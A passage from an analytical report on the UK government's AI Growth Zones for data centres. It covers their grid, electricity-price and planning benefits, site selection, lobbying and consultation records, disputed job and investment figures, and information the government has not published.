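Most of that time would come from the planned grid priority. Zones and other strategic projects would be offered freed capacity before other projects, and the government could reserve capacity for them at a particular connection point. Both mechanisms required changes to the industry's rules, so neither was ready when DSIT announced them. DSIT was also exploring ways for developers to build their own high-voltage lines and substations, and promised every zone engineering help with connection delays.

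Cheaper electricity is available only in some places. Wind farms in Scotland and northern England sometimes generate more than the lines to the south can carry, and the system operator then pays some of them to generate less. A data centre nearby can use that power, and DSIT plans to pass on the savings. From April 2027, subject to legislation, the discount would be up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East, with a review in 2030.

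DSIT says the discount could save a 500 MW data centre up to £80 million a year. A site that size running at full capacity all year would use 4.38 million megawatt-hours and save £105 million at the Scottish rate, so DSIT seems to have assumed it would run at about 76% of capacity. Lanarkshire may save less, because the discount applies to charges for using the public electricity system and DataVita plans to supply much of its own power.

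Most of the planning help is for England. DSIT proposed national policy that would give zones "significant weight" in planning decisions, and it said ministers could protect land for the zones or take over a stalled application. It promised only to work with the devolved governments of Scotland and Wales, which run their own planning systems. A £4.5 million team of planning experts would support councils across the UK.

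English councils would also keep all growth in a zone's business rates, the tax on commercial property, for 25 years. DSIT estimated this would be worth £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site. The policy gives councils a reason to approve data centres, but it excludes areas that already have a similar arrangement.

The North East is therefore the only designated zone that can get the English planning help, retained rates and an electricity discount. Culham can get the first two but not the discount, while Lanarkshire can get the largest discount but neither of the English measures. The two Welsh zones get none of the three, and Cumbria has a discount rate but no designated zone. All five zones get grid priority, up to £5 million for local skills and AI adoption, and a dedicated account manager in government. They can also seek public finance, and the guarantee in Lanarkshire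 is the clearest example so far of a zone receiving it.

DSIT published these terms more than five months after the deadline for a summer decision, so firms and councils that applied in spring 2025 could not have included a discount or a tax receipt in their financial plans. DataVita probably applied later, so it may be the only successful bidder that knew the terms.

### What the chosen sites have in common

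All five zones build on earlier plans or existing data centres. In 2024, UKAEA was marketing Culham, Blackstone bought the Cambois site and Stena Line proposed its data centre. Vantage and DataVita already had working data centres. EuropeanPowell, who advised on a campaign group's report about the programme, argues that the North East zone "renamed an existing project". That fairly describes how the zone began, but a zone could still be worthwhile if it gets an existing project its power several years earlier.

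An existing project was not enough to win designation. The government designated North Wales, which had neither an investor nor full approval, but has not designated northern Lincolnshire, despite its planning permissions and private investors. This suggests that readiness was not the main test.

Its location probably helped North Wales win a zone. The government has put two zones in England, two in Wales, one in Scotland and none so far in Northern Ireland, and it announced the North Wales zone on the same day as the Wylfa reactors. The government's wish to spread the zones could also explain why the North East got one and neighbouring Teesside did not, although the dispute over BP's hydrogen plant is another plausible reason.

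Many of the chosen sites, but not all, are on former industrial land. Cambois, Prosperity Parc, Trawsfynydd and Bridgend all fit the promise to focus on deindustrialised areas. Culham, however, is a research campus in a prosperous county, and much of the land in DataVita's planning notices is green belt.

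## What information requests and planning data show

Most public information about the zones comes from government announcements. Campaign groups, journalists and a property data firm have checked some of it using the lists of meetings that departments publish and freedom of information requests, which oblige a public body to release documents unless an exemption applies. They looked at who had access to ministers, where the figures for jobs and investment came from, and whether the zones have prompted any building.

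### Who ministers met

Every quarter, government departments list the outside organisations that ministers and the most senior civil servants have met. *Zoned Out*, which the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption published on 27 October 2026, covers meetings about data centres from July 2024 to June 2026. It uses the lists of 11 departments, as Smoke reported in *The Government Claims It Consulted Green Groups on Data Centres* (2026). *Zoned Out* found that 84% of ministers' stakeholder meetings on data centres were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met two community groups, both after the government had decided to designate their areas. No environmental group met a minister, permanent secretary or director general (the last two are the top grades of civil servant).

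EuropeanPowell, who advised on the report, gives more of its figures. Ministers met 137 businesses, some several times, and businesses made up 242 of the roughly 305 appearances by outside organisations. Trade unions had one meeting. In the three months before DSIT set out the zones' benefits in November 2025, all 30 organisations that ministers met about AI infrastructure were businesses.

The 84% figure is weak evidence of bias, because a policy meant to attract private capital will involve many meetings with companies. The figure also covers data centres in general, not only the zones. The absence of environmental groups is harder to explain, since the application criteria covered water supply, low-carbon power and the reuse of industrial land.

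In July 2026, before the report came out, DSIT told Novara Media, without going on the record, that it had engaged with environmental organisations through correspondence and at conferences. Novara Media then made two information requests for details. DSIT refused both, saying that even checking whether it held the information would take more than the legal limit of 24 hours' work. Smoke also contacted 20 large environmental organisations. Nine replied, including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the RSPB, and all nine said the government had not consulted them while it was writing the policy. DSIT may still have engaged with some of the other 11.

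Lists of meetings also leave out letters. In Foxglove's *Data centres National Policy Statement and environmental impact* (2026), civil society groups wrote to the technology secretary in February 2026 about energy use. One of their complaints was that the technology industry had already engaged with the government. The fact that the government received their letter does not mean it consulted them.

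The government has since disbanded DSIT, and the Cabinet Office has taken over AI policy. Barber (2026) approached the Cabinet Office about the report but printed no reply in *Green Party accuses Labour of being ‘charmed by corporate lobbyists’*.

More surprisingly, Spotlight on Corruption found that ministers and top officials held just one meeting with local authorities before designating their areas, even though the formal criteria required councils' support. According to EuropeanPowell, the five zones affected ten councils and devolved governments. Five of the ten had no contact with DSIT's ministers or top officials before designation, apart from their formal applications. Two exchanged a few emails, and a Welsh cabinet secretary had a 15-minute video call with a junior minister. The Scottish Government evidently had some contact too, because it released documents when asked for its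 discussions with the same ministers and officials (*Discussions about the selection of North Lanarkshire as an AI Growth Zone*, 2026).

Spotlight's evidence indicates that the people who took the final decisions heard in person mostly from business. It does not prove that DSIT ignored councils, because the lists leave out everyone below director general. More junior staff probably handled the applications and would have read the councils' letters of support. Access at the top did not guarantee a zone either. The Tees Valley mayor had it but did not get a zone for Teesworks, while North Lanarkshire Council got a zone without any contact at that level.

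The lists may understate business access. EuropeanPowell points out they omit meetings held by Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and by the prime minister's business adviser, who reportedly met US technology executives 16 times in a year.

### Public consultation and the Data Centre Covenant

Spotlight on Corruption criticised the government for holding no national consultation on the zones or on AI data centres, unlike Germany, Canada and Ireland, which had held them for their data centre strategies. Developers ran the local consultations. EuropeanPowell reports that QTS, Cambois's developer, sent out 115,000 leaflets, and that Vantage asked Bridgend residents why they thought data centres were important to Wales.

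The criticism needed updating a day later, on 28 October, when the government opened a consultation on the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026). The consultation runs until 8 January 2027. The statement sets out how ministers should decide applications for very large data centres. It applies only to England, but three of the five zones are in Wales and Scotland, and the consultation opened nine months after the government designated the last of them.

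In the petition *Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres*, Pownall asked whether the government should restrict or halt further building. The petition had more than 39,000 signatures by late November, according to *UK Government Rejects National Consultation on Environmental Impact of AI Data Centres* (Orwell, 2026). On 23 November, ministers rejected a national consultation, arguing that environmental effects should be assessed through individual planning applications. Campaigners replied that case-by-case assessment could miss the combined effect of many data centres.

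The government did make one concession to local opposition. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), also published on 28 October, contains five tests for developers:

- covering the energy costs they create
- investing in the local community
- meeting high environmental standards
- creating lasting jobs and apprenticeships
- strengthening national security

The covenant is voluntary, but "strategic" data centres must pass the tests to get extra government help. Their developers must agree a Local Benefit Plan, a programme of local spending linked to the size of the project, and report each year on energy and water use. According to Clark and colleagues, these data centres get quicker access to grid connections in return, and "exceptionally strategic" ones may run on-site generation, such as gas turbines, while they wait.

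The grid offer gives developers a good reason to sign up. Orwell reports that the government has yet to publish detailed eligibility criteria or say how it will enforce the tests, so it is less clear how much developers will have to do. Kat Jones, director of the charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland (APRS), told Alexander (2026) that the covenant was "completely lacking in teeth".

### Where the job figures came from

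The government's job figures for three of the zones came from one developer. In September 2024, a year before the North East became a zone, the government said the data centre campus at Cambois would bring more than 4,000 jobs. Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked for the source, and the government named Northumberland County Council. The campaign group Foxglove, working with the Financial Times, then asked the council for its source. The council said the figure came from QTS, the developer, which had needed the council's permission to build.

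The figure for the North East zone, announced in September 2025, was 5,000 jobs. EuropeanPowell writes that DSIT has acknowledged that this estimate also came from the developer. The government promised 5,000 jobs in South Wales too. When Foxglove asked how it had calculated this figure, the government said it had used evidence from Cambois, "conservatively scaling projected jobs". According to EuropeanPowell, DSIT told APRS that it had scaled the North East figure again to get 3,400 jobs for Lanarkshire. The government commissioned an outside estimate only for North Wales, from the consultancy Oxford Economics.

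DSIT's scaling method is unclear. South Wales has 5,000 promised jobs for a little over 1 GW and £10 billion of investment, and Lanarkshire has 3,400 for 500 MW and £8.2 billion. Lanarkshire has more promised jobs per megawatt (6.8 against about 5) but fewer per billion pounds (415 against 500), so DSIT cannot have scaled by power alone or by investment alone.

The totals also combine very different kinds of work. For Cambois, the published parts fit together like this:

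| Type of job | What it means | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Work that lasts until the campus is built | 1,200 |
| Permanent, on site | Staff who run and guard the buildings | 400 |
| Indirect and induced | Jobs at suppliers, and jobs that depend on workers spending their wages | 2,700 |

The figure of 400 permanent jobs comes from Clark and colleagues, who describe a £10 billion campus of up to ten data centres. That is about 40 people per data centre and £25 million per permanent job. The other two figures, 1,200 and 2,700, come from APRS, as reported in STV News' *Ministers accused of using ‘hugely inflated’ jobs figures for data centres*. APRS concluded that only 100 people would work at the campus, apparently by subtracting those two figures from a rounded total of 4,000. With 400 permanent staff, the three figures add up to 4,300, which fits the government's "over 4,000".

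APRS's claim that data centres employ few people for their cost is better supported. It found that data centres in northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster, had created three jobs per $100 million invested, compared with 168 in manufacturing there. At the exchange rate STV News used, 400 permanent jobs for £10 billion also comes to three per $100 million.

The government replied that APRS "fundamentally misrepresents how jobs are counted for major infrastructure projects". It said that construction and supply-chain jobs were real jobs, and that it had never claimed thousands of people would work inside a data centre. It compared data centres to energy networks, whose value lies mostly in what other businesses do with them.

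This is a fair defence of counting construction and indirect jobs, which is common practice for large projects, but it does not justify taking the estimate from a company that wanted planning permission and applying it to other companies' sites. The government has also not always distinguished clearly between types of job. The UK Government's *More than 3,400 jobs and targeted support for local communities* described all 3,400 jobs in Lanarkshire as high-value, while Scottish Business News reported that about 800 were high-value and the rest were in construction. On that split, construction would account for about three-quarters of the Lanarkshire jobs, compared with just over a quarter at Cambois, and none would be indirect. It is hard to see how both breakdowns could come from the same evidence.

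### The £20 billion for the North East

The government said the North East zone could attract £30 billion, but Blackstone had committed only £10 billion of that. When Spotlight on Corruption asked about the other £20 billion, DSIT answered that it was an estimate of the additional investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, according to EuropeanPowell.

DSIT calculated what it would cost to build enough data centres to use the available power, but no investor had offered the money. At about £27 billion per gigawatt, the ratio implied by another government announcement, £20 billion would pay for roughly 730 MW. The government did say "up to", but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard left out that qualification in *Scotland's first AI growth zone*, calling the North East zone "a £30 billion initiative".

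Ministers have been more careful with the national total. In January 2026 they told Parliament that they expected the zones to support at least £28 billion of private investment. Blackstone's £10 billion, the £10 billion announced for South Wales and the £8.2 billion for Lanarkshire add up to £28.2 billion, so ministers probably left out the £20 billion. They also gave a total of up to 15,000 jobs, although the separate announcements for the North East, the two Welsh zones and Lanarkshire add up to 16,800.

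### Has designation added anything?

Search Acumen, a property data firm, used a freedom of information request to count planning permissions in areas with zones. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* gives the results. South Oxfordshire, the district that includes Culham, granted one relevant permission in 2025, down from five in 2024 and eight in 2023. North Tyneside granted ten, up from four.

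Neither trend shows much about the zones. South Oxfordshire's count was already falling before the government named Culham in January 2025, and UKAEA does not appear to have found a partner who could apply to build there. In North Tyneside, many of the projects were in the planning system before the government designated the zone in September. The council's ten permissions are also separate from the ten data centres planned at Cambois, which is outside its area, in Northumberland.

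Permission counts would be a weak measure this early even with better data. A minor alteration counts the same as a campus. Data Centre Review quotes Andrew Lloyd, managing director of Search Acumen, as saying that many of the schemes were minor and many were still undecided. Lloyd thought the figures offered "no reassurance" to developers relying on zone status to speed up consent, but accepted that some might be waiting for a grid connection before paying planning fees. DSIT published the zones' benefits only in November 2025, too late to affect more than a few of that year's permissions.

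Culham never had to meet the requirement that a zone be able to support 500 MW, and at first it had only about a fifth of that power to offer. A shortage of grid power could therefore explain the slow progress there, although Data Centre Review cites the 500 MW requirement to argue that it cannot.

The evidence is clearer in the North East, where the ten large data centres already had planning permission when the government designated the zone. EuropeanPowell adds that no others were planned. Designation therefore cannot have helped the ten get permission, but it could still help them get financing or power sooner, and faster power was DSIT's main claim for the zones.

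The criteria made it likely that the effect of designation would be hard to see. The safest choice under them is a site that already has land, planning consent and power, but such a site is also the most likely to go ahead without help. The effect would be easier to see at a less advanced site, which would be more likely to miss the deadline.

Zone status may also matter less for planning than it once did. Clark and colleagues note that English councils must now give "substantial weight" to the national need for data centres, wherever they are proposed. In September 2026, the government said in its reply to Cottle-Hunkin's petition, *Introduce urgent moratorium on AI Data Centres and BESS*, that proposals inside and outside the zones faced the same planning scrutiny.

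A better test would compare each site's grid connection date before and after designation. It would also help to follow strong bids that did not win, such as northern Lincolnshire's. If Cambois gets its power years before the approved campus at Elsham, designation will probably be part of the reason.

### What the government has not released

Outsiders cannot yet make that comparison properly because they do not know which bids came close. DSIT does not appear to have published who made the 56 formal proposals, any scores, or its reasons for choosing the winners. Nobody outside government can reconstruct the ranking without weights for the criteria. The Lanarkshire application also remains withheld. Spotlight on Corruption says the government has released no national assessment of the programme's environmental and social impact.

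Some secrecy is reasonable, because applications may include land prices, customers' names and the terms of grid agreements, and publishing those could hurt a company that is still negotiating. But that is a poor reason to withhold a list of applicants or a short explanation of each decision. Several bidders have already publicised their own bids, and the government could explain why North Wales got a zone with no investor in place without revealing anyone's prices.
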